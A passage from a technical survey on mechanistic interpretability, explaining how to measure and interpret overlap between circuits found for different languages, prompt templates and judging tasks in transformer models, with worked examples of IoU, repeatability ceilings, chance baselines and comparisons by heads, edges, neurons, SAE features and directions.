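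A stricter comparison keeps the hubs in the random circuits. The simplest version keeps the edges that appear in every task's circuit and draws the rest at random. A more thorough version preserves the number of edges into and out of each node. The researcher picks two edges in a circuit, *u* → *v* and *x* → *y*, and replaces them with *u* → *y* and *x* → *v* if the model has the new edges and the circuit does not. After many swaps, the first MLP has as many connections as before, but to different nodes. The overlap between the real circuits then has to exceed the overlap between the rewired ones.

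*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* uses another version of the baseline for individual weights, which preserves each weight matrix's share of the total importance. But a baseline can preserve too much. If English and Spanish agreement share a mechanism built around one MLP, a baseline that preserves that MLP's connections will treat part of the mechanism as background.

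Circuits for unrelated tasks are probably the best baseline, because they contain whatever hubs the model uses. They should come from the same search method and be about the same size as the circuits being compared. If the circuits for English and Spanish agreement have an IoU of 0.30, but those for English agreement and English name completion have an IoU of 0.28, there is little evidence that the two languages share anything specific to agreement.

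The baseline overlap between circuits for different tasks can be very high. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, component circuits found with EAP-IG had IoUs between 0.62 and 1.00 for every pair of tasks, and the circuits for Boolean logic and name completion were identical. A component IoU of 0.8 between two languages would therefore not be remarkable in those models.

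Wu and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks as a control in a study of sparse models, which have few nonzero weights. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The increase between tasks was comparable to the increase between templates on one of their two coding tasks. They therefore did not conclude that sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all templates, because the model may have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

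### Absolute values, cut-offs and near-zero scores

Selecting edges by absolute score can inflate the overlap, because an edge counts as shared even if it promotes the right verb in English and suppresses it in Spanish. Reporting how many of the shared edges have the same sign in both languages corrects for this.

Removing the signs from the scores can lower their correlation as well as raise it. Suppose four heads score 0.4, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.5 in English, and 0.5, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.4 in Spanish. The correlation is 0.98 with the signs and −1 without them, because only the small differences in size remain, and these are reversed between the two languages.

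The cut-off *k* also affects the measured overlap. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared the top ten heads for name completion with the top ten for a task about the colours of objects. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although heads that copy a word to the output seemed to play a role in both models. At *k* = 10, a head used in both tasks does not count as shared if it ranks 11th on one of them, whereas a very large *k* makes any two conditions overlap. Papers should plot overlap against *k*, with the overlap expected by chance on the same graph.

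Correlating the full score maps avoids choosing *k*, but most entries are close to zero. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), only 6 edges outside the name-completion circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. A rank correlation weights the order of thousands of unimportant edges as heavily as the order of the important ones, so the correlation can be very low.

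Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG scores with true patching scores. Across all edges, EAP's ranking agreed better with true patching by Kendall's rank correlation, even though EAP-IG often found more faithful circuits. When only the top 50 edges or fewer were compared, EAP-IG generally overlapped more with true patching.

### One pair of circuits under four scores

Suppose a model has 32,491 edges, with 100 in the English circuit and 400 in the Spanish circuit. In this example, the scores are invented and given in logits, the full model's clean-versus-corrupted difference is the same in both languages, and edges in neither circuit score zero.

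| Edges | Number | English score of each | Spanish score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both circuits, strongest | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| In both, stronger in English | 16 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| In both, stronger in Spanish | 16 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| In both, weak | 54 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| English circuit only | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Spanish circuit only | 310 | 0 | 0.002 |

Two common scores suggest that the circuits are largely shared, and two suggest that they are mostly different.

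| Score | Calculation | Value | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap coefficient | 90/100 | 0.90 | shared |
| Pearson correlation | over all 32,491 edges | 0.95 | shared |
| IoU | 90/410 | 0.22 | different |
| Top-20 overlap | 4/20 | 0.20 | different |

The IoU is low because the Spanish circuit includes 310 weak edges, which together account for only 17% of its total score. The top-20 overlap is low because a difference of 0.02 logits swaps two groups of 16 edges in the ranking. With *k* = 36, the overlap would be 1.

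The Pearson correlation is high partly because more than 32,000 edges score zero in both languages. It is 0.47 over the 36 strongest edges alone. If the zeros were replaced with tiny, unrelated scores, the Pearson correlation would hardly change, but the Spearman correlation over all edges would be about 0.01.

The two circuits share 90 edges, while random sets of 100 and 400 edges would share only about one, so a significance test would show only that the overlap is above chance. The importance-weighted overlap, 2.76/4.12 = 0.67, is probably the fairest single summary of this pair. It includes the weak Spanish edges but gives them little weight, and it is only as accurate as the edge scores.

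## Separating real differences from sampling noise and rewording

Two searches on different samples of English prompts rarely return the same circuit, even with the same task and model. An English circuit and a Spanish circuit will therefore usually have an IoU below 1 even if the model processes the two languages identically. To estimate how much overlap to expect in that case, researchers split the data from one condition in half, find a circuit from each half, and measure the overlap between the two circuits. This estimate is called the repeatability ceiling.

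### Measuring the ceiling

For English and Spanish agreement, the procedure is:

1. Split the prompts in each language at random into two halves. If the Spanish prompts are translations of the English ones, split both languages the same way.
2. Find a circuit in each of the four halves, using the same method and the same number of edges.
3. Score the overlap between the two English halves and between the two Spanish halves. The average is the ceiling.
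4. Score the overlap between each English half and the Spanish half that contains the other items.
5. Repeat with at least ten random splits and average the results.

Step 4 compares halves that don't contain translations of each other's sentences. This matches the within-language comparison, where the two halves have no items in common.

Suppose the English halves have an IoU of 0.62, the Spanish halves 0.54, and the English and Spanish halves 0.40. The ceiling is 0.58. If the chance floor is 0.01, then

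rescaled overlap = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.40 − 0.01) / (0.58 − 0.01) = 0.68

A value of 0 means the circuits overlap no more than unrelated circuits do, and a value of 1 means changing the language alters the circuit no more than changing the sample does.

The rescaled score differs from the share of the mechanism that the two languages have in common. Even in a search without noise, with a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0, two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score only 0.33. The score also depends on the choice of floor. If circuits for unrelated tasks overlap at 0.25, using that as the floor lowers the 0.68 above to 0.45. And when the ceiling is close to the floor, such as 0.10 and 0.05, a change of 0.02 in the observed overlap moves the rescaled score by 0.4. Researchers should therefore always report the observed overlap, ceiling and floor as well.

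Splitting the data also lowers the ceiling, because smaller samples give noisier edge scores. It's a mistake to compare a ceiling from half-size samples with an overlap between circuits from the full datasets.

The ceiling accounts only for noise from the choice of prompts. If EAP scores an important edge too low in every sample, both circuits omit it, and the error doesn't reduce their overlap.

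### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Each edge has an average score over all prompts of a given kind, which researchers estimate from a limited sample. In GPT-2 small, they calculated exact patching scores for each prompt and found that an edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

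If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. This hardly matters for an edge that scores twice the cut-off, but edges within about 10% of the cut-off will enter the circuit in some samples and not in others.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, they used EAP-IG on name completion, subject-verb agreement and predicting a later year, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They varied the data by bootstrapping (drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement), generating fresh prompts, and paraphrasing the prompts.

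| What changed | Mean edge IoU, as published | Mean over the same five model-task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| Fresh prompts | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The published averages are not quite comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The last column includes only the pairs with a score in all three rows. It also leaves out agreement in GPT-2 small, which had an IoU of 1.00 under resampling but for which the default search returned a one-edge circuit.

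The bootstrap scores are unexpectedly low. A bootstrap imitates drawing a new dataset of the same size, so it should change the circuit about as much as fresh prompts do. Something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the number of prompts. On name completion in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, and the fresh-prompt circuits on only 15%. The fresh-prompt score is therefore a better ceiling for the paraphrase score, and by that standard paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than new data did.

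Changing the search settings had larger effects. For each task, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from seven settings with the median circuit of the group. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the lowest IoU was 0.086 on the later-year task and 0.071 on name completion. The 0.071 comes from two circuits, of six and nine edges, that share one edge. Each disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of prompts. On the later-year task, five circuits with 10 to 23 edges all had an error rate of 20%. Circuits this small may have little influence on the output, in which case their differences aren't surprising.

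Name completion in the base Llama model scored even lower, at 0.016. But the two circuits had 7 and 448 edges, and 7/448 is 0.016, so the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one.

These results show that comparing two conditions requires identical search settings, but they are weaker evidence that models have no stable circuits. When the researchers varied many settings together on the later-year task in GPT-2 small, 330 circuits drew on only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, though just seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The researchers acknowledge that a score weighted by importance might reveal a stable core, so anyone who uses such a score should compute its ceiling too.

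One tentatively suggested minimum for a stable circuit is a mean IoU of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In the study that proposed it, only one of the eight model-task pairs met this threshold, and that pair's circuit had a single edge.

### A less noisy edge score

A more repeatable search raises the ceiling and makes a real difference between languages easier to detect. CEAP, the correction to EAP-IG proposed by Wu and colleagues, is meant to provide this. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient over K steps, while CEAP multiplies step by step. If *a*ₖ is an edge's activation at step *k* and *g*ₖ is the gradient of the recovery measure there, then

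CEAP score = Σ *g*ₖ · (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ)

with the sum running from *k* = 0 to K − 1. This quantity is the edge's conductance. Take two steps in which the activation goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with gradients of 0.2 and 2. EAP-IG gives 1 × 1.1 = 1.1, while CEAP gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.38. If the gradient is constant within each step, 0.38 is exactly how much this edge changes the measure. EAP-IG almost triples it because the large gradient applies to only a tenth of the movement.

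Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real transformers mix their branches in more complicated ways, so the researchers also tested repeatability. They drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task, searched each sample for a circuit and compared all six pairs of circuits, keeping templates separate. Across four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did. CEAP's circuits were also about as faithful as EAP-IG's, which matters because a method could achieve high overlap by returning the same irrelevant circuit every time.

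### Templates that use different circuits

Wu and colleagues kept templates separate because circuits differed between them. In GPT-2 small, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts and compared every pair. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Sampling noise cannot explain this, since it would also lower the overlap within a group.

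In one example, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. Their IoU was 0.126, so they shared about 164 edges, compared with 17 expected by chance. Running the first circuit on the second prompt flipped the model's preference from the right verb form to the wrong one.

These two prompts share a label, but their tasks differ. In the second, the noun that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts is the last token, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the first, attention has to bring the number there from earlier words. This difference could explain both the two groups and why one prompt's circuit fails on the other.

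A task can have unlimited possible templates without needing unlimited circuits. In Wu and colleagues' agreement dataset, two groups were enough to cover the 15 pairs of templates. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the number of possible templates, but a practical goal would be to find a circuit for each group and learn to predict which group a new template belongs to.

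Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different method. It traces a circuit from one prompt without a corrupted counterpart. How much a head attends from one token to another depends on the vectors at both positions. The method splits these vectors into the contributions of earlier components along separate directions. It then removes the most influential contributions until the head's attention falls below a threshold. Each removed contribution becomes an edge, and the method repeats these steps for the component it came from. An edge therefore specifies what one component sends to another as well as which components are connected.

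GPT-2 small's circuits for name completion clustered by the order of the names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"), while Pythia-160M's circuits clustered by smaller changes in wording. Heads in different clusters received different signals. The model reused components across four languages, but the signals were often specific to a language. The distances between circuits were consistent with how closely the languages are related.

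This resembles the first toy model, in which English and Spanish share every component but use different codes. However, Franco and colleagues trace what makes a head attend to a token, not what the head copies from it. A head could use different signals to find the subject in two languages and still copy grammatical number in the same form.

### Circuits that no prompt uses

When a search averages edge scores over a mixture of templates, the resulting circuit may not describe any of them. In this invented example, each circuit consists of the three edges with the highest scores:

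| Edge | Template A | Template B | Half A, half B | 80% A, 20% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | **0.9** | 0 | **0.45** | **0.72** |
| Q | **0.5** | 0 | 0.25 | **0.40** |
| R | 0 | **0.8** | **0.40** | 0.16 |
| S | 0 | **0.6** | **0.30** | 0.12 |
| T | **0.2** | **0.2** | 0.20 | **0.20** |

An even mixture of the two templates produces the circuit P, R, S. No prompt uses these three edges together, and the circuit omits T, the only edge that both templates need. If the signal in template A has to pass through P and then Q, this circuit also fails on every template A prompt.

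Now suppose the English prompts are an even mixture of templates and the Spanish ones are 80% template A, while the scores for each template are identical in the two languages. The English circuit is P, R, S and the Spanish circuit is P, Q, T, so their IoU is 0.20 only because the template proportions differ. The repeatability ceiling won't reveal this, because with enough prompts both English halves have the same mixture and return the same circuit, giving a ceiling of 1. Researchers should find a separate circuit for each template or at least use the same proportions in every language.

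Training might also produce models that use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this with sparse models on two Python tasks, closing a string with the right quotation mark and distinguishing what follows "else" from what follows "elif". Reducing the nonzero parameters from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the mean IoU between templates from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the else/elif task. Overlap between the tasks also rose, so these increases are weak evidence that the models use one circuit for all templates.

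The comparison with ordinary dense models further weakens the case for sparsity. On the quotation task, the two dense models had IoUs of 0.37 and 0.38, higher than any sparse model. On the other task, only the sparsest model exceeded both dense ones. Making activations sparse as well as weights lowered the overlap on both tasks.

### Rewording the instructions of a judge

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* seems at first to contradict the template results. It covers five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models rate grammaticality, entailment, sentence similarity, response quality, and review sentiment. The recovery measure is the expected rating, which is the sum of the ratings from 1 to 5, each multiplied by its probability.

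The paper measures repeatability by comparing the circuits found on two halves of each task's prompt pairs, over ten splits. With 100 edges per circuit, the mean edge IoU between halves ranged from 22% to 78%, depending on the model and task, while random sets of edges overlapped by at most 7%.

It then tests two degrees of rewording in two of the models. The first changes only the instruction, for example from a question about how grammatical a sentence is to a command to rate its grammaticality on the same five-point scale. The second also rephrases the question and changes labels, for example from "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" to "Statement A:" and "Statement B:". The rescaled scores below assume a floor of 5%, the top of the range reported for random edges in this test.

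| Model and task | Split halves | Reworded | Reworded and relabelled | Rescaled, reworded | Rescaled, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% | 1.71 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
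| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The paper concludes that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data. Its example is the most favourable of the six cases, entailment in Qwen2.5-7B, where the overlap between wordings at 200 edges was 74.9%, compared with a split-half ceiling of 65% to 70% and a random overlap below 5%. The conclusion also holds on average at 100 edges (62% for rewording, 65% for split halves), but in four of the six cases the overlap for rewording is 8 to 18 points below the ceiling.

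Two overlaps exceed the ceiling, probably because the reworded prompts keep the same test items, while the two halves used to set the ceiling share none. The halves are also smaller samples. Both differences raise the overlaps for reworded prompts relative to the ceiling, so rewording probably changes the circuit more than the table indicates.

Adding the new labels and question lowers the overlap by another 10 to 28 points. The paper attributes this drop to the labels, but the rephrased question could also contribute. Most of the resulting overlaps fall within the 24% to 49% range that the paper reports for different judging tasks. The overlap is still far above chance, but little of it may be specific to the task.

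A high rescaled score can be misleading. For Gemma-3-12B on grammar, relabelling leaves an overlap of only 34.1%, but the rescaled score is 0.97 because the split-half overlap, between circuits found on two halves of the data, is hardly higher. The search was too noisy to detect a difference. More data can help. On reviews, the same model's split-half overlap rose from 22.4% with 145 pairs to 46.5% with 500.

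Changing the search method reduced circuit overlap more than rewording the instruction did. When the judge study replaced ordinary gradients with different rules for the backward pass, the new circuits had a mean edge IoU with the originals of 0.43 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 in Gemma-3-12B at 200 edges. Rewording alone never reduced the overlap below 0.53 at that size.

### Why the results differ

The amount of rewording is probably part of the explanation. A reworded instruction leaves the text to be rated and the required answer unchanged, whereas a new agreement template can change the whole sentence, including the position of the noun that determines agreement. But the number of changed words is a poor predictor of whether the circuit changes, because swapping two names was enough to change it in GPT-2 small.

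The judge models are also much larger than GPT-2 small and perform a different task. But size cannot be the only reason for the disagreement, because findings also differ on name completion within GPT-2 small. Méloux et al. found a mean IoU of 0.89 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, while Wu et al. and Franco et al. found that circuits depend on the template.

Averaging may reconcile these results. Méloux and colleagues averaged over a dataset and obtained circuits of about 20 edges, while the other two teams found a circuit for each prompt. Paraphrasing a sentence doesn't necessarily change the order of its names. If every paraphrased dataset contained the same mix of name orders, the averaged circuits would look alike even though individual prompts used different ones. The judge study also averages over prompts, so it too could miss groups of prompts that use different circuits.

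None of these studies varied one factor at a time. A cross-language study could do so by measuring three overlaps with samples of equal size: between halves of one template in one language, between two templates in the same language, and between two languages using matched templates. If these overlaps are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.45 respectively, language affects the circuit, but less than rewording the prompt does.

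## How the unit of analysis changes the verdict

Every overlap score depends on what the researcher counts. English and Spanish circuits in one model can share all of their attention heads and none of their edges, or share no heads and still represent grammatical number along the same direction. Researchers have counted units ranging from whole layers to single directions, so a finding of high overlap can be consistent with a finding of low overlap in the same model.

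| Unit | Two conditions look the same if | What it can hide | What it can split apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | the same layers have large effects | different heads inside one layer | one step that happens a layer later in one language |
| Head or MLP | the same components matter | different information passing through a component | two heads that do the same job |
| Edge | the same connections matter | different signals on one connection | equivalent routes |
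| Neuron | the same neurons matter | unrelated jobs done by one neuron | a concept spread over many neurons |
| Learned feature | the same dictionary entries matter | information missing from the dictionary | a concept divided among several entries |
| Direction or subspace | the same change to an activation has the same meaning | which components write and read it | different directions that later components treat alike |

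The units run roughly from coarse to fine but are not strictly nested. An edge includes the component at each end, so circuits with no components in common cannot share an edge. They can still share a direction, because all components write to the same residual stream.

### Layers, heads and MLPs

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 attention heads in each of its 28 layers, so English and Spanish prompts could both depend on layer 20 but use entirely different heads there. Overlap scores for whole layers are still useful for comparing models of different sizes, or for excluding the early layers where the model assembles words differently across languages.

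Counting heads gives a more specific answer. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) show this for retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in a prompt. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model a question about that sentence. A head gets a point each time the model outputs a token from the hidden sentence and the head's highest attention weight is on that token. The head's score is its points divided by the length of the sentence, and any head that averages at least 0.01 over 600 prompts counts as a retrieval head. They ran this test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans.

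| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads in at least one language | 203 | 183 | 212 |
| Share common to all five languages | 57.6% | 45.9% | 41.5% |
| Share found in one language only | 13.3% | 12.0% | 25.9% |

The share of heads common to all five languages is a strict measure, because it excludes a head that just misses the threshold in a single language, such as Swahili. The published counts also allow pairwise comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, a language has on average about 160 retrieval heads and shares about 140 of them with another language, for an IoU of roughly 0.78. The figures for Llama and Phi are about 0.68 and 0.65. Random sets of 160 heads from Qwen would have an IoU of 0.11, so chance does not explain the sharing. Patel and colleagues saw a rough correlation between the extent of sharing and the amount of non-English training data, but three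 models are too few to establish one.

These numbers cover only heads that copy. When the hidden sentence was in one language and the answer had to be in another, mostly different heads connected the sentence to the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 heads for this cross-language task and the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads had only two heads in common for English, German and Swahili, and none for Afrikaans. Masking the top 25 cross-language heads lowered Llama's average accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test from 29.3% to 8.6%. Masking the top 25 retrieval heads lowered it to 12.1%, and masking random heads lowered it to 25.5%. Researchers who claim that languages share "the heads that retrieve information" therefore have to specify whether those heads only copy or also translate.

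MLPs are an even coarser unit than heads, because one MLP contains thousands of neurons. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* identifies a core shared by the circuits for rating a text and for classifying it. Merged over three tasks, this core contains no attention heads in three of the five models, and one head and nine MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B. Since Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found every MLP in every circuit they examined, sharing a few MLPs is weak evidence of a shared way of judging. The study's ablations are better evidence, because in four of the models, disabling the core hurt performance on tests of general knowledge no more than disabling random components did, with one exception.

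In the MLPs of Gemma-3-12B, from layer 25 onwards, most of the strongest features in the rating circuit signalled only that the next token would be a number, while a smaller group varied with the rating itself. This suggests that an MLP can contribute to both format-specific processing and judgement, which a node-level count cannot separate.

### Edges

Suppose heads A1 to A4 each connect to heads B1 to B4 in a later layer. The English circuit has the edges A1→B1, A2→B2, A3→B3 and A4→B4, while the Spanish circuit has A1→B2, A2→B3, A3→B4 and A4→B1. The circuits share all eight heads but no edges, so their node IoU is 1 and their edge IoU is 0.

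The judge study shows a similar pattern as models get larger. In Gemma-3-12B, the 200-edge circuits for any two judging tasks share about half of their components or more. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B also use largely the same components across tasks, but their circuits overlap less in edges than those of the smaller models. Comparing edges alone suggests that the larger models process the tasks more separately, while comparing components suggests that the tasks are still closely related.

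The paper's explanation is that larger models have several equivalent routes for the same signal. Its main evidence is that the highest-scoring edges in these models also vary between samples of data for a single task, while the components stay the same. So some of the drop in edge overlap probably comes from instability rather than a difference between tasks. To separate the two, a researcher needs one repeatability ceiling for edges and another for nodes. The chance floors also differ, so the gap between the raw edge and node scores doesn't measure the amount of rewiring.

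Edges can also hide a difference, as in the first toy model, where English and Spanish carry number over identical edges in different codes.

### Neurons

A neuron is a single coordinate in an MLP's hidden layer. Neurons are easy to count and disable, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If the English and Korean circuits both include that neuron, it may have a different function in each.

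For multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two or more facts, the verdict can depend on whether one looks at neurons or at how attention heads use them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, conclude that factual knowledge is in neurons shared by all the languages they tested, but that attention heads often fail to route information to the right neurons in languages with less training data. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered Washington when asked in English for the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship, but Toronto when asked in Italian.

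Sun and colleagues used attribution patching to find the neurons and attention heads that were important for answering 100 questions. They checked what each neuron does by looking at the words its output weights promote and the texts that activate it most. One neuron in layer 24 promotes "Washington" in both English and Chinese, and responds to the name in English, Spanish and Italian texts. This is stronger evidence of overlap than a matching neuron index alone.

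The heads also looked shared, since seven of the ten most important ones were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. But in the Faris example, one shared head drew on neurons related to America in English and to Canada in Italian. Heads attend to tokens, not neurons, so presumably different neurons shaped the vector at the token the head was reading. Amplifying the America neurons and suppressing the Canada neurons changed the Italian answer to Washington. Counting shared heads would therefore miss that this head read different information in the two languages.

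However, this example compares a correct answer in English with a wrong answer in Italian. The same head might also draw on the wrong neurons when the model makes a mistake in English. Comparing the Italian failures with English failures would show whether the routing difference comes from the language or from the error.

Their repair experiment leaves the same doubt. Fine-tuning the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples raised average accuracy over eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%, and most languages other than Japanese improved, which fits a shared mechanism. But fine-tuning the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised it to 17.6%, about two thirds of the gain, so much of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on tuning the heads that the circuit analysis ranked highest.

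### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and each has its own direction. For an activation **x**,

**x** = **b** + Σ *fᵢ*(**x**) **v***ᵢ* + **ε**

where **b** is a constant vector, **v***ᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ*(**x**) is how strongly the feature is active, and **ε** is the part the dictionary fails to reproduce. A transcoder has a similar dictionary but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In both, a feature is often easier to interpret than a neuron. "The same" now means that the same dictionary entry is active, or has an effect, in both languages.

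The dictionary is a product of training, and two good dictionaries for the same model can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a model represents number in one coordinate (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) and language in another (+1 for English, −1 for Spanish). An English plural is then (1, 1) and a Spanish plural is (1, −1). A dictionary with the features "plural", "singular", "English" and "Spanish" reproduces every case perfectly, and so does a dictionary with one feature for each combination, such as "English plural". The two languages use the same number features in the first dictionary, so the IoU for those features is 1, but they share no features in the second, so the IoU is 0.

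Standard SAE training favours combined features because it penalises the sum of the feature activations, to keep few features active at once. Representing an English plural takes a total activation of √2 (about 1.41) with one combined feature, but 2 with separate features for "English" and "plural". The dictionary therefore learns a different plural feature for each language, even though the model represents plurals in the same way in both.

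The languages in the training data can cause the opposite error. Suppose Spanish represents number weakly along a direction that English also uses, and strongly along one that English never uses. A dictionary trained on English is unlikely to include the Spanish direction. Only the shared feature would then appear in the comparison, so the overlap would look complete even though most of the Spanish signal is in **ε**. Researchers can check for this by patching **ε** as if it were another feature and reporting its effect in each language.

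Brinkmann and colleagues carried out one of the broadest feature comparisons, covering 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Llama's training data was mostly English, while Aya was built for these languages. The comparison had four steps:

1. Take sentences labelled with grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense, and add up each sentence's activations at layer 16.
2. For each property and language, train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the summed activations.
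3. Train an SAE at the same layer and use attribution patching to estimate how much each feature affects the probe's output.
4. Take the 32 most influential features in each language and calculate their IoU.

The overlap reached 50% for some properties. If that score compares two languages at a time, about 21 of the 32 features match. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

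They also found that disabling all the multilingual features in Llama reduced the probes' accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. The definition of "multilingual" was loose, since a feature only had to be in the top 32 for two languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. But disabling just the most multilingual quarter reduced accuracy to 64%, so features shared by many languages account for most of the effect.

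The overlap between different properties averaged 13.9%, which is a useful baseline because random sets of 32 features would hardly overlap. Masculine and singular shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, presumably because many words mark both together. A feature that two languages share for "singular" could therefore partly represent gender.

The main limitation is the probe. It reads the activations directly, so a feature can affect the probe's result even if the model never uses that feature to produce a word. Brinkmann and colleagues addressed this by changing tense, gender and number features during machine translation, and report that the translations changed accordingly. This suggests that the features affect the model's output, though in only a few languages.

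The dictionaries are a further concern because both were trained on 250 million tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection. The researchers checked that the dictionaries also reproduced activations from other languages well, but a dictionary could do so overall and still miss a small signal for a particular ending. The similar results for Llama and Aya do not rule this out, since both dictionaries were trained on the same text.

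### Features from balanced training data

Harrasse and colleagues avoided this bias by training their cross-layer transcoders on activations sampled equally from their five languages. To score how widely each feature is shared, they counted the 16-token sequences in each language where it was active. If *p*ₗ is the fraction of those sequences that are in language *l*, then

multilingual score = −(Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ) / log 5

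The score is 1 for a feature equally active in all five languages and 0 for a feature active in just one. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. A feature split evenly between French and German scores 0.43, but one with 80% of its activity in English and 5% in each other language scores 0.48. The mostly English feature seems more multilingual because it is at least slightly active in every language.

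The earlier finding that sharing peaks in the middle layers held for every mixture of training data, from 20% to 90% English, and also in Llama-3.2-1B. In a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, the score still peaked in layers 5 and 6 of 12. This is good evidence that models can share features across languages without using English as an intermediate language. The 4-layer models had no such peak, but they were also trained on simple stories instead of web text, so their lack of depth may not be the only reason.

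How much languages shared features depended on what the model was predicting. When Harrasse and colleagues traced the features behind individual predictions, they found that the features used to predict determiners were mostly language-specific, while other predictions passed through multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. Averaging over all features would hide this difference.

Their multilingual score measures activity, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues measured effect on a probe. A feature that is active in five languages could influence the output in only two of them. The two studies agree about shared features despite using different dictionaries and measures, which makes the general conclusion more credible. But neither percentage measures the share of a circuit that two languages have in common.

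### Directions and subspaces

A direction is a line in activation space, such as the one from singular to plural, and a subspace is a set of such directions. One attention head can write number in one subspace and tense in another, so two languages may use the same head for different functions. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

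In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) report figures for edges, nodes and directions from the same experiment. Their nodes are SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. They connect two features in successive SAE layers if both are active on the same prompts and their directions are similar, then keep the connections most specific to a behaviour. The paper acknowledges that these edges are not proven causal links. Each layer's steering vector is the average of the directions of all the features selected there. They ran the procedure on two samples of prompts for each behaviour and compared the results.

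| Overlap between two samples | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edges (Jaccard) | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Nodes (Jaccard) | 0.861 | 0.622 |
| Steering vectors (cosine) | 0.898 | 0.969 |

The choice of unit even changes which behaviour looks more stable. Toxic text has the higher edge and node overlap, but sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) has the more similar steering vectors. This experiment compares repeated samples, not languages, so its figures set a ceiling for comparisons between languages. An edge IoU of 0.58 between English and Spanish sycophancy circuits would match that ceiling, but someone who saw only that score could easily conclude that nearly half the mechanism differed.

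Averaging explains much of the gap. If two sets of *n* features have none in common, but every pair of features has a cosine of ρ, then the cosine between the two averages is

*n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

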